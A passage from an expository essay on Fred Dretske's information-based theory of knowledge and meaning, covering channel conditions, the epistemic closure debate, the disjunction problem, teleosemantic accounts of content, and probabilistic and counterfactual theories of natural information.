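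Dretske answered by appealing to channel conditions, the circumstances that a calculation of information holds fixed. In his example, a voltmeter's spring might weaken or snap, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might interfere with it. An engineer who calls the meter a noiseless channel knows about these possibilities but leaves them out of the calculation. If every logical possibility counted, everything would be noise and nothing would be communicated. Dretske assigned a probability of 0 to the failure of a channel condition. He treated the sense organs the same way. Herman, a normal adult watching football, could in some sense be hallucinating the whole game, but Dretske thought this sense of "could" has no bearing on what Herman's eyes can transmit.

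Dretske compared information with emptiness. A refrigerator is empty if it contains no food, even though it contains air and perhaps dust. Someone who insists on counting molecules has changed what counts as a thing, rather than discovered that no refrigerator is ever empty.

The comparison deals well with broken springs but less well with Suppes's standard errors. An engineer can set aside a snapped spring as a departure from normal working, but the scatter in a good instrument's readings is part of its normal working. Suppes stressed that physicists long ago stopped expecting to trace all of this scatter to causes they could remove. These errors happen all the time, so it would be odd to give them a probability of 0. Dretske could say that the gauge carries only the information that the pressure lies within a certain range of the reading, and he did mention tolerances. But if the errors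 follow the usual bell curve, no finite range is certain to contain the true value. With a range of five standard errors on either side, the gauge is wrong about once in 1.7 million readings, which is less often than a given ticket wins Dretske's lottery. Dretske would have to say that the attendant knows the pressure but the ticket holder does not know the ticket will lose, so the size of the chance can't explain the difference.

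### Which possibilities count

Relevant alternatives are the possibilities a person must be able to rule out to know something. Johnny's arrival is one, but Herman's hallucination is not. The theory now depends heavily on this distinction, and Dretske had no formula for drawing it.

Frequency alone doesn't settle the matter, as the gauge and the lottery show. The facts about somebody's surroundings clearly matter too. If Jimmy had no twin, the mere thought that he might have one would not stop you from knowing him when you saw him. In another case from the literature, a man falls asleep in a planetarium whose dome has a few real windows. He wakes up having forgotten where he is and sees a star through one of them. He does not seem to know that he is looking at a star, because the projector's points of light look just like stars. Somebody looking up in a field would know, even if the light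 reaching their eyes were exactly the same.

Dretske rejected the view that relevance depends on what people are discussing. Contextualists hold that we apply higher standards for knowledge when somebody has raised a sceptical possibility, so that "she knows she has hands" can be true in a shop and false in a philosophy seminar. According to Jäger, Dretske objected that this answer to scepticism is available only to people who never think about scepticism.

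Still, Dretske conceded "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to be a channel condition. He did not regard this as an objection, because he thought our concept of knowledge, closely analysed, contains the same element. That may well be right, but such an element fits less easily with his claim that information is an objective commodity that existed before any minds did. If whether the spring is a fixed condition depends partly on an engineer's purposes, so does whether the pointer carries the information that the voltage is 5.

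The best defence seems to be to treat information as relative to a set of channel conditions, just as it is relative to k. Given that the spring is sound, whether the pointer's position guarantees the voltage is a matter of fact, and tree rings carried information about rainfall before anybody looked at them. Only the choice of conditions is pragmatic. But this defence makes information too easy to come by. Relative to the condition that all monkeys are infallible, an alarm call carries the information that an eagle is near. A theory of knowledge based on information then needs a way to pick out which of these relative facts matter. Picking those whose fixed conditions a person needn't rule out in order to know would be circular, because it uses knowledge to explain knowledge.

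### The zebra and the painted mule

Channel conditions have an odd consequence. The voltmeter's pointer can carry the information that the voltage is 5. If the voltage is 5, then it isn't 3 with a weak spring making the pointer go too far. Yet we don't seem able to find out whether the spring is weak by looking at the pointer.

Dretske had accepted consequences of this kind since *Epistemic Operators* (1970). There he observed that if Q necessarily follows from P, and it is true that P, then it is true that Q. The same holds for "it is a fact that" and "it is necessary that", but he denied that it always holds for "somebody knows that". In his best-known example, visitors at a zoo see striped animals in a pen and know that they are zebras. If the animals are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules. But the visitors haven't checked for paint, and painted mules would look the same. Dretske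 concluded that the visitors know the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules.

Dretske denied closure, the principle that if you know that P, and know that P entails Q, then you know that Q. Careful versions also require that you believe Q on the basis of P and the entailment, since people don't believe everything that follows from what they know. Closure is very plausible, because we extend our knowledge by deduction all the time. But a sceptic can use it to argue that you don't know that you have hands. If you did, you could deduce, and so know, that there is a material world, which the sceptic says you can't know. This argument fails if closure is false.

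Jonathan Vogel (1990), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, disputed the example, arguing that visitors who know the animals are zebras also know that they are not disguised mules, because they have good evidence about what zoos are for and how they work. This is persuasive about zoos, but it relies on evidence the visitors already had, so it doesn't show that seeing the stripes gives them any information about whether the animals are painted. As Jäger notes, Vogel also granted that closely related examples, such as one about the theft of a parked car, may count against closure.

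Information is one of several routes to knowledge that might not be closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* lists it with perception, testimony, proof and memory in a general argument that knowledge isn't closed because none of the ways of gaining or keeping it is. Dretske argued this way himself, but his definition of information seems to imply that information is closed.

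### Whether information is closed

Jäger set out the difficulty in steps. Let r be what the visitor sees, F the animal's being a zebra, and G its not being a painted mule.

1. The sight carries the information that F, so p(F | r, k) = 1 and p(F | k) < 1.
2. F entails G.
3. Therefore p(G | r, k) = 1, since whatever follows from something certain is certain.
4. p(G | k) < 1.
5. Therefore the sight carries the information that G.

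The sight causes the visitor to believe that the animal is a zebra, and this belief helps to cause the belief that it is not a painted mule. So a signal carrying the information that the animal is not a painted mule has caused the visitor to believe it, which is what Dretske's analysis requires for knowledge. One might object that the sight is only part of the cause, because the visitor also has to know that zebras aren't mules. Jäger responds by asking what could be safer than a belief produced by a valid inference and a signal that guarantees the belief is true. Since Dretske agreed with the sceptic that we can't know we are not deceived, Jäger concludes that Dretske must either become a sceptic or give up his theory of information.

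The third step is beyond dispute, so the argument depends on the fourth. Jäger defended it on the grounds that Dretske takes scepticism seriously, so the probability that a sceptical hypothesis is true can't be zero. Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, answered that this doesn't follow. Perhaps nobody can know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but we can't infer anything about its probability from that. Baumann also argued that the fourth step is false. What we know beforehand (k) consists of ordinary facts, such as how Jack walks, and these entail that there is a material world. Given k, the probability that there is a material world is therefore already 1. No signal can raise it, so no signal carries the information that there is one.

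This works for the material world, but it is less clear that what a visitor knows about zoos *entails* that there are no painted mules in this pen. A simpler argument covers both cases. Let h be the hypothesis that the animal is a painted mule. By Bayes' theorem,

p(h | r, k) = p(r | h, k) × p(h | k) / p(r | k)

A painted mule would look just like a zebra, so p(r | h, k) is high. If h had any probability before the visitor looked, it would still have some afterwards. Then it would not be certain that the animal is a zebra, and the first step would be false. The first and fourth steps therefore can't both be true when the rival hypothesis predicts the signal the visitor receives.

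In an invented example, a visitor approaches a pen that is equally likely to hold a giraffe or a striped animal, and sees stripes.

| Proposition | Probability before and after, with painted mules excluded | Probability before and after, with painted mules at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | 0.5 → 1 (carried) | 0.499 → 0.998 (not carried) |
| It is not a giraffe | 0.5 → 1 (carried) | 0.5 → 1 (carried) |
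| It is not a painted mule | 1 → 1 (not carried) | 0.999 → 0.998 (not carried) |

In both columns, the sight of a zebra fails to carry the information that the animal is not a painted mule, though it does carry the information that the animal is not a giraffe. If painted mules are possible at all, seeing stripes makes them slightly more likely, because it rules out the giraffe. So the clause "less than 1 given k alone" keeps information from being closed in the kind of case where Dretske wanted it to.

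The result has an awkward consequence. In the middle column, it is uncertain beforehand but certain afterwards that the animal is a zebra *and* not a painted mule, so the sight carries that information. A visitor who believes the conjunction because of what they see therefore knows it, but does not know its second half. That sounds much worse than the original claim about zebras. The clause also seems to give the wrong kind of reason for a lack of knowledge. Dretske included it because nobody can learn what is already settled, but it would be strange if we failed to know that there is a material world because it was too certain to begin with.

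Shackel (2006), in *Shutting Dretske's door*, took a position between Jäger's and Baumann's. He argued that Jäger's closure principle is incompatible with Dretske's definition and that the step from it to the sceptical cases is invalid. But he also proposed conditions that any account of signalled information should satisfy, and argued that the way Dretske's account satisfies them commits Dretske to closure in some of the cases where Dretske wanted to deny it. Baumann had seen an earlier manuscript, in which the principle applies only where the denial of the sceptical hypothesis has a prior probability below 1. He objected that this condition is never met, so the principle is true but empty. The principle isn't empty in the giraffe example, but Baumann's objection seems correct for hypotheses that predict the same signal.

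Dretske's view of the dispute changed. Jäger reports that Dretske at first accepted the criticism but was optimistic about repairing the theory. In a published reply in 2006, he agreed with Baumann and Shackel that, technically, information as he had defined it is not closed. But he thought this point did little to help him answer the sceptic, and he looked for a different way in which information fails to be closed. His dissatisfaction is understandable, since the probability of a painted mule is 0 in the middle column only by assumption, and the sceptic asks what justifies that assumption.

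### Alternatives that change with the question

D'Alfonso has also translated Dretske's definition into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which makes the role of relevant alternatives easier to see. A signal carries the information that s is F if s is F in every relevant possibility in which the signal occurs. As long as the set of relevant possibilities stays the same, the signal also carries the information that anything that follows from s being F is true. For example, if the animal is a zebra in every relevant possibility in which stripes are seen, it is not a painted mule in any of them.

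Closure can also fail if the set of relevant alternatives changes with the question. The relevant alternatives are giraffes and lions when we ask whether the animal is a zebra, but asking whether it is a painted mule makes painted mules relevant too, and the visitor can't exclude them. This account is closer to what Dretske originally said about zebras, and it explains, without appealing to excessive certainty, why the visitor seems not to know whether the animal is painted.

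But changing the set of alternatives threatens the xerox principle, by which information passes along a chain. The stripes carry the information that the animal is a zebra, and its being a zebra guarantees that it is not a painted mule, but the stripes don't carry the information about that second fact. D'Alfonso therefore accepts that the nesting of one piece of information in another needs restricting. The xerox principle would then hold only within a fixed set of alternatives. Dretske used the principle without this limit to argue that information requires a probability of 1. He could keep the argument for chains within a single set, but he would have to explain why it is acceptable for a chain to break when the set changes but not when each link is only 99% reliable.

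Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that Dretske's account does obey closure. In Mattingly's view, arguments to the contrary rely on the KK thesis, according to which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Dretske rejected that thesis with good reason, since a voltmeter can carry the information that the voltage is 5 without carrying the information that it is working properly. On Mattingly's reading, if scepticism is false we can know a great deal about the world, but we can't know that scepticism is false. Ordinary deduction still yields knowledge, including in the case Dretske had found incredible in 1970, where a visitor to the zoo who knows that the animal is a zebra can work out, and know, that it is not a painted mule.

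## False belief and the step from information to representation

Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information, so he still had to explain belief. He hoped to explain it with information too, but information in his sense is always true, while beliefs can be false. So a belief can't simply be a brain state that carries the information that something is so.

A signal carries many nested pieces of information at once, but a belief normally has only one content. Dretske therefore had to explain how a state could have a single content, as well as how that content could be false.

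### Seeing a duck and recognising it

Dretske started from the difference between perceiving and believing. You can see a duck far off in dim light without recognising it as a duck. He guessed that a two-year-old's experience of the world is as rich as any adult's, but that the child lacks the ability to turn it into reliable beliefs. Similarly, if you glance around a room with 28 people in plain view, you see all 28, but you don't form the belief that there are 28 because you have no time to count. Dretske thought that your experience contains this information even though you never turn it into a belief.

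He described this as a difference between two ways of coding information. Experience holds it in analog form, so the information that something is an apple comes with information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it, as in a photograph. The belief that it is an apple holds the same information in digital form, without those other details.

Suppose a car has a thermometer that shows the engine's temperature and a warning light that comes on above 100°C. When the thermometer reads 104, it carries the information that the engine is above 100°C, but only nested in the more specific information that it is at 104°C. When the light is on, it carries the information that the engine is above 100°C and nothing more specific about the temperature. In Dretske's terms, the thermometer codes that fact in analog form and the light in digital form. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II* and the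 chapters that follow it, sums up the resulting view as saying that the content of a cognitive state is the piece of information it carries that is not nested in any other information it carries. The light's content is therefore that the engine is above 100°C, which is only one of the many things the light guarantees.

Dretske regarded the loss of detail as the essence of having a concept. To recognise the letter A rather than just pass on its input, a program has to discard the size, colour and orientation of each example, so that very different inputs produce the same kind of internal state.

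But digital coding doesn't yet allow for mistakes. If a short circuit turns the light on while the engine is cold, the light does not carry the information that the engine is hot, and so far we have no other reason to say it means that.

### Learning what a bird is

Dretske's 1981 solution was to distinguish a type of state from its instances. A blue patch on a map means that there is water in a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake and there is only sand. It means this because mapmakers use blue patches to carry that information. A particular patch can fail to carry that information and still have the meaning of its type.

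Dretske thought that learning gives brain states a role similar to having an assigned meaning, although nobody assigns meanings to them. We show a child birds and other animals, and correct the child's answers, until some type of internal state responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. How this happens was, as far as he was concerned, a miracle. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has produced a new instance of the type of state that developed to carry information about birds. This instance doesn't carry the information that the aeroplane is a bird, but it still represents the aeroplane as one, so the child has a false belief.

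The account must also explain why a child who has learned about water has a concept of water and not of oxygen, since every sample the teacher approved contained oxygen. Dretske answered that the child's response depends on the properties that carry the information that something is water, not on those that carry the information that it contains oxygen. We can check this by offering the child rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water.

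That test works only when something could have one of the two properties without the other. No sample could be water without being H₂O, so no test of this kind can show that a child's concept is of one and not the other. Yet believing that something is water is plainly different from believing that it is H₂O. The test might also show that the child has learned less than the teacher hoped, since a child who calls vodka "water" may have only a concept of clear liquids. Dretske allowed for this, and said that early concepts may only approximate ours and that children refine them later.

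### Bird, or bird or aeroplane?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known objections to this account in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains one of them, which is that nothing marks the end of the learning period. Children use words correctly and incorrectly for years, and it is hard to say when, if ever, they finish learning. Dretske needs a boundary because a response to an aeroplane helps to settle what the state means if it occurs during training, but the same response is an error if it occurs afterwards.

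Fodor's other objection would apply even if the training had a definite end. Suppose no aeroplane flew past during the lessons. If one had, the child would have called it a bird, since the child's brain worked the same way then as it did the next day. So even during the lessons, the state guaranteed at most that there was a bird or an aeroplane. But if that is its content, the child who later says "bird" on seeing an aeroplane has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Whenever something seems to cause a state by mistake, we can add that thing to the state's content, so that the state is no longer mistaken.

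We can't appeal to the teacher's intention that the child learn about birds, because that intention also has content, and Dretske was trying to explain how anything comes to have content. More lessons would not help much. If the teacher shows the child an aeroplane and says "no", this excludes "bird or aeroplane" as the meaning of the child's concept but not "bird or kite", and no course of lessons can include everything the child might mistake for a bird.

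Dretske could perhaps treat the absence of aeroplanes as a channel condition of the lessons, like the soundness of a voltmeter's spring. Given that condition, the child's state guarantees that a bird is present. But if only the absence of kites is a condition, the same state guarantees only that a bird or an aeroplane is present. We would need a reason to prefer one set of conditions to the other. The obvious reason is that the state is supposed to mean *bird*, but that assumes what Dretske wanted to explain.

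Cummins adds that the account covers only learned concepts, though some concepts may be innate, and that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly. Dretske could stipulate that training counts as learning only if it produces a perfect indicator, but then there may be no learning at all.

Fodor's own solution did not require a learning period. He argued that aeroplanes set off the child's state only because birds do, while birds would still set it off if the child learned to recognise aeroplanes. The state's content is the cause on which the other causes depend in this one-sided way. Cummins objected with the example of somebody who mistakes shrews for mice. If a mouse-like appearance no longer set off the state, neither animal would. If only one of the animals lost that appearance, the other would still set it off. The dependence is one-sided only if we imagine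 a change in the observer in one case and a change in the animals' appearance in the other. Another difficulty is that an electrode in the brain could presumably produce the state whether or not birds did.

### The function of indicating

In 1986 and 1988 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Indicating that something is so is nearly the same as carrying the information that it is so, and still requires a probability of 1 under the channel conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he had to remove the reference to what the receiver already knows, because knowledge itself has content, which he was trying to explain.

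Indication can't be false, but something can have a function and fail to perform it. Cummins quotes Dretske's formula from 1986, which in slightly simpler words is:

*d*'s being G means that *w* is F if and only if *d*'s function is to indicate the condition of *w*, and *d* performs this function partly by indicating, through being G, that *w* is F.

For example, a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. If somebody fills the tank with water, the gauge still represents the tank as full of fuel, which is false. When a device's state correlates with more than one quantity, its function can also determine which one it represents. The height of a column of mercury may depend on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could represent temperature if its function is to be a thermometer, or air pressure if its function is to be a pressure gauge.

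The designer gives a fuel gauge its function. For parts of organisms, most philosophers in this tradition appeal to natural selection. A part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that caused selection to favour them. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what pineal glands did for the animal's ancestors. (Some philosophers prefer to define functions without history, partly because "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that came together by accident a moment ago, would otherwise have no beliefs.)

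Dretske tested the idea on marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align the cell with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the direction of magnetic north slopes downwards, so bacteria that swim that way leave the surface water, where the oxygen would kill them, for the low-oxygen sediment below. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. If somebody moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up to the surface and dies.

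This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is oxygen-free water. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they worked properly, and the bacterium died because the field no longer led away from oxygen. The history of selection seems to support both descriptions, since the magnets helped earlier bacteria find oxygen-free water *by* following the field. Dretske conceded that the example was not a clear case of error.

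Dretske thought that a more complicated creature could settle what the bacterium's internal state represents. He imagined a bacterium that also has a temperature sensor, which helps because surface water is usually warmer. Either sensor can produce the internal state R that makes the bacterium change direction. R therefore does not indicate anything about the magnetic field or a change in temperature, since either sensor may have produced it. The only thing R indicates on every occasion is the direction of oxygen-free water. A critic can still say that R indicates "a magnetic change *or* a change in temperature". Dretske replied that if the creature can learn to use new signs, there is no fixed list of such alternatives, because the signs change over its life and only the oxygen-free water they lead to stays the same.

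Requiring learning would prevent any creature that can't learn from having a state with a definite content that could be false, even if evolution had given it good eyes. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, but that left him without an explanation of how innate perception could be about distant objects. Cummins also noticed that functions contribute nothing to the argument. Dretske excluded the magnetic field because R would not vary with it even in ideal conditions, which is a fact about correlation. The disjunction problem therefore remains. If mice and shrews both produce a state under ideal conditions, we can't use the argument to tell whether the state's function is to indicate mice alone. Godfrey-Smith likewise concluded in *Indication and adaptation* (1992) that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function had failed, though he thought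 the failure pointed towards a better theory.

### The frog and the black dots

A frog darts out its tongue at anything nearby that is small, dark and moving. Such things are often flies, which feed the frog. Fodor argued that if all the flies around the frog are small dark moving things, and all the small dark moving things are flies, then we can equally well say that natural selection favoured snapping at flies or snapping at black dots. So we can't tell from the function of the frog's detector which of them it represents. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks this objection did much to persuade people that the whole project might be hopeless.

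Ruth Millikan looks for the answer in how the frog uses the state. On her account, every representation stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and the two have evolved or learned to work together. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist. When a beaver splashes the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors because there was danger, so a splash means that there is danger here and now. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that catches prey. Catching things helped earlier frogs when the things were food, so the state means that there is food at that spot, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake.

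Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call and run into trees when they hear the leopard call, and each call means whatever would make the response appropriate. The eagle call therefore means *eagle*, although it also makes a shadow and a frightened monkey more likely, because looking up protects a monkey only from the eagle. In the running example, a third of eagle calls come when there is no eagle. Those calls still mean *eagle*, so they are false.

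Critics complain that Millikan's account makes contents too specific. Catching a fly helped the frog's ancestors only if the fly had no infection and no crow was waiting nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food and no crow". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of producing states with that content only if signs of infections and crows reached it, and none do. This seems a good reply, but it limits content to what the frog's eye could get information about, so her account no longer depends on the consumer alone.

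The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a harder case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk straight into a pack of them if there were a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts this consequence, although most people would probably say that the kimu just sees something red.

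Karen Neander's account gives that answer. She holds that a sensory state represents whatever the perceptual system was selected to respond to by producing that state. The kimu's system responds to red, and the frog's responds to small dark moving things. Neither could have been selected for responding to the absence of snorf or to the nutritional value of a fly, because neither was ever causally sensitive to those. The frog's eye also responds to the light the fly reflects. To exclude the light, Neander needs a further clause, that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object and not the other way round.

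Millikan and Neander therefore disagree about when the frog is wrong.

| What happens | Millikan: "there is food here" | Neander: "there is something small, dark and moving here" |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy frog snaps at a fly | True | True |
| A healthy frog snaps at a lead pellet moving past | False | True |
| A frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand | False | False |

Neander's main argument is that the contents her account assigns are the ones scientists need to explain how frogs see. Theories of vision usually suppose that an animal represents an object's visible features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is edible. Her account, which she offered only for perception, can't cover all thought, because we can think about tomorrow and future events don't cause present thoughts.

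Both sides agree about what frogs snap at, why they do so and what snapping did for their ancestors, so it is hard to see what further fact about frogs could settle the dispute. Karl Bergman has argued that we can accept some indeterminacy in what frogs represent if we have reason to think that it doesn't extend to human beliefs. That may be right about frogs, but we still need such a reason. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that no existing informational or teleological account picks out contents as fine-grained and definite as those we assume mental representations have.

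### What is left for information to do

If a signal's function fixes its content, the signal need not carry information in Dretske's strict sense. A beaver's splash can mean danger even if no splash has ever guaranteed it. Millikan requires only that splashes coincided with danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile.

"Often enough" may not be very often. Suppose a monkey that looks up loses *c* in wasted effort when there is no eagle and gains a net benefit of *b* when there is one. If the probability of an eagle given a call is *p*, looking up is worthwhile on average when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = 0.67, *b* need only exceed about half of *c*. If nine calls out of ten were false alarms, *b* would have to exceed nine times *c*, which is still plausible when the alternative is being eaten. Natural selection could then preserve a call that means *eagle* and is usually false.

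If the calls had nothing to do with eagles, a monkey that looked up at every call would do no better than one that looked up equally often at random, and selection would not favour listening. So signal and state must have been correlated at some time in the consumer's history, which means that the mutual information between them was then above zero.

But the correlation doesn't determine the content. The frog's state is more closely correlated with black dots than with food, yet on Millikan's account it still means food. Neander uses a causal notion of information, so her theory depends on what produces a state, not on probabilities. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, contrasts this with theories on which a state represents what it has the function of covarying with, and finds that the two kinds of theory assign different contents. On Nicholas Shea's account, some representations don't need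 correlation. Their parts may instead be related to one another as things in the world are, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground.

It is also hard for theories that rely on correlation or selection to allow for errors that everybody always makes. Mendelovici (2012) gives the example of colour in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. It could turn out that nothing has the colours we see, in which case our experience of colour is always wrong in the same way. If our experiences get their content from what they track, it is hard to see how they could have come to represent properties that nothing has.

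Dretske can still define knowledge by his strict notion of information, but a signal must then meet a much stricter standard to provide knowledge than to establish meaning. Monkeys could acquire a state that means *eagle* by relying on calls that, by Dretske's standard, never allow them to know that an eagle is there.

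## Signals that raise probabilities without making anything certain

Monkeys benefit from alarm calls that, by Dretske's definition, carry no information that an eagle is near. The same is true of most signals animals rely on, and this is perhaps the most common complaint about his theory. Scarantino calls it the stringency problem, and his examples of signals that fail Dretske's test include bee dances, frowns and deer tracks in snow. Dretske could treat a doorbell's wiring as a fixed channel condition, but children who ring and run away are an ordinary hazard of doorbells, so a ring still doesn't guarantee a visitor.

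Several philosophers have therefore proposed weaker conditions. Most of these allow an alarm call to carry information about an eagle, but they differ on which calls do so and why.

### Changing a probability

On Scarantino's theory, a signal carries information about a state if and only if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data d:

p(s is F | r, d) ≠ p(s is F | d)

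The information is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls. The background data take the place of Dretske's k, but they can be any set of propositions, whether or not anybody knows them. For a monkey that can't see the sky, the alarm call carries positive information because it raises the probability of an eagle from 0.1 to 0.67. For a monkey already watching the eagle, the probability is 1 before and after the call, so the call carries no information about the eagle.

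Background data can even reverse what a signal supports, as in an example by I. J. Good that Scarantino cites. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no white ones and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black crow. Black crows are about ten times as common in the world that also has a white one, so this observation counts against the claim that all crows are black, which we would expect it to support. If the two worlds were initially equally likely, the probability that all crows are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

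The theory uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between overall and incremental support. Overall support is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, and incremental support is how much the evidence has raised that probability. An alarm call gives the presence of an eagle a lot of incremental support but only moderate overall support. Silence gives a clear sky high overall support but little incremental support, because it raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.99. Dretske required some incremental support and the greatest possible overall support. Scarantino requires only that the probability change, and he measures the change by pointwise mutual information.

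Scarantino doesn't require any reason for the correlation. If you know that all the coins in somebody's pocket are silver, then hearing that a coin came from that pocket tells you that it is silver. The correlation is an accident, since putting a copper coin in the pocket would not have turned it to silver, and tomorrow the pocket may hold copper. Scarantino answers that this affects whether we can rely on the correlation in future, not whether it carries information now. That seems right for somebody who has a list of what is in the pocket, but it helps an animal less, because an animal usually has only its past experience to go on.

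### Coincidence and probability-raising

In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann points out that "correlation" can mean two things. One is the degree of coincidence, which is the proportion of calls made when an eagle is present (67% in the running example). The other is probability-raising, which also depends on how often an eagle is present when no monkey calls. If an eagle were also present on 67% of the silent occasions, the degree of coincidence would be the same, but a listener would learn nothing from a call about whether an eagle was present.

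Animals respond to whether a signal raises the probability of an event, not only to how often the two coincide. The psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When a shock came with 40% of the tones and never without one, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. They learned it almost as well when a shock came with only 20% of the tones, again never without one. But when the chance of a shock was 20% with or without a tone, they hardly learned it. Shocks came with the same share of tones in the last two groups, so only probability-raising can explain why one group learned the association and the other hardly did.

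Stegmann concludes that probability-raising helps to explain how animals acquire their responses, by learning or by evolution. But it isn't enough by itself. A rat that already expects a shock after a certain noise doesn't learn to expect one after a light that later accompanies the noise, although the light also makes a shock more likely. Quails that fall ill after drinking blue water learn to avoid it, but quails that fall ill after drinking flavoured water don't.

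Stegmann also doesn't think that scientists always mean probability-raising when they talk about information. Rats can learn to avoid a food after eating it once and then falling ill, even if X-rays caused the illness. Researchers describe such learning in terms of information, though it is hard to see how one accidental pairing could raise a probability. Scarantino could reply that one pairing is still evidence, and that it changes how likely illness is relative to the rat's experience.

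### Had there been no eagle

Cohen and Meskin replaced probabilities with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had been different. The blog post *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* quotes their definition, on which x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if x would not have been F had y not been G. They exclude cases where y had to be G, and they also require that x is in fact F and y is in fact G.

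Suppose a monkey sees an eagle and calls. The call carries information about the eagle if the monkey would otherwise have kept quiet, but not if a passing vulture would have made it call anyway. A false alarm carries no information about an eagle, because there isn't one.

This theory works well for two pairs of cases that were awkward for Dretske. If you know only that a ball came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you would have had the same evidence if the ball had been white. But a fairly accurate witness who says that a ball is red would probably have said something else if it had been white. Similarly, you learn nothing about your own lottery ticket from knowing the odds, since they would have been the same if it were the winner. You do learn about it from a newspaper's report of the result, even if the paper has occasional misprints, because it would have printed your number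 if you had won.

The theory does less well with Dretske's shell game. Scarantino objected that, under the theory, a player who has already looked under the first two shells does not get the information that the peanut is under shell 4 from finding shell 3 empty, since shell 3 might have been empty even if the peanut had not been under shell 4. Cohen and Meskin held that both this player and the one who has not seen the first two shells receive that information, but only the first comes to know where the peanut is, because only the first also has information from the earlier shells. This would explain the difference between the players, but it assumes that the peanut would have been under shell 3 if it had not been under shell 4, which the rules of the game do not guarantee.

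Cohen and Meskin wanted to define information without mentioning what anybody knows. The shell game suggests that their definition may still depend on a receiver's knowledge when we decide which alternatives to consider. The standard theory of counterfactuals looks at the possible situations most similar to the actual one. David Lewis, who developed the theory, accepted that the relevant similarities vary with context and interest.

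Hilmi Demir, who defended conditional probabilities against the counterfactual theory, argued that the theory mishandles conjunctions. The same blog post reports that the standard logic of counterfactuals conflicts with some simple properties of information flow. An invented case in which a monkey calls when an eagle is overhead shows how this can happen. Without the eagle, the sky would have been empty and the monkey silent, so by the counterfactual theory the call carries information about the eagle. But if somebody had been flying a kite that looked just like an eagle, the monkey would still have called, so the call doesn't carry the information that the thing overhead isn't a kite, even though no eagle is a kite.

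Dretske might have welcomed this result, which matches his view of zebras and painted mules. But the conjunction is again a problem. If "there is an eagle and it isn't a kite" were false, the sky would most likely be empty, and the monkey would have been silent. So the call carries the information that there is an eagle and it isn't a kite, but not that it isn't a kite.

### Signs that recur nearby

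In work from 2000 and 2004, Ruth Millikan required a correlation that holds for a reason, though it need hold only within some region or period. An alarm call may be a sign of eagles in one forest but not in another. According to Stegmann, she also required the correlation to have been strong enough to influence how animals use the sign, through learning or natural selection. An individual call must also be connected with an eagle in the usual way, which excludes false alarms.

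Stegmann finds a tension here. If a call carries information because its type correlates with eagles, false alarms should carry it too, since they belong to the same type. But if only calls caused by eagles carry information, then correlation isn't what makes them informative.

A local theory also has to say which region counts as local. In Millikan's example of the bacterium with magnets, the direction of magnetic north is strongly correlated with a lack of oxygen if we count only northern waters, but the correlation may disappear if we count the whole ocean. Nothing in the bacterium's surroundings determines which region we should count. We could even count only the water inside a huge Star of David centred on the bacterium. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

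Millikan thought this problem was fatal to Nicholas Shea's account, on which a signal carries information about a state if it raises the chance of that state within some domain and for a common natural reason. In 2013 she proposed that the right reference class is the set of cases the animal or its species has sampled. Something is then a sign only for an animal that can use it, much like a shelter. Scarantino welcomes her proposal as a special case of his own view, since what an animal has sampled is one kind of background data.

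Scarantino's solution depends on how he understands probability. Millikan had also objected that a bomb's fizzing can be a sign that it will explode even if no such bomb has ever fizzed before, and so there is no frequency to appeal to. Scarantino replies that the probabilities can instead be rational degrees of belief given the data, and that these exist even for unique events. But information defined this way can't be used to explain what belief is, which was already the problem with reading Dretske's probabilities as degrees of belief.

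### A probability as the content

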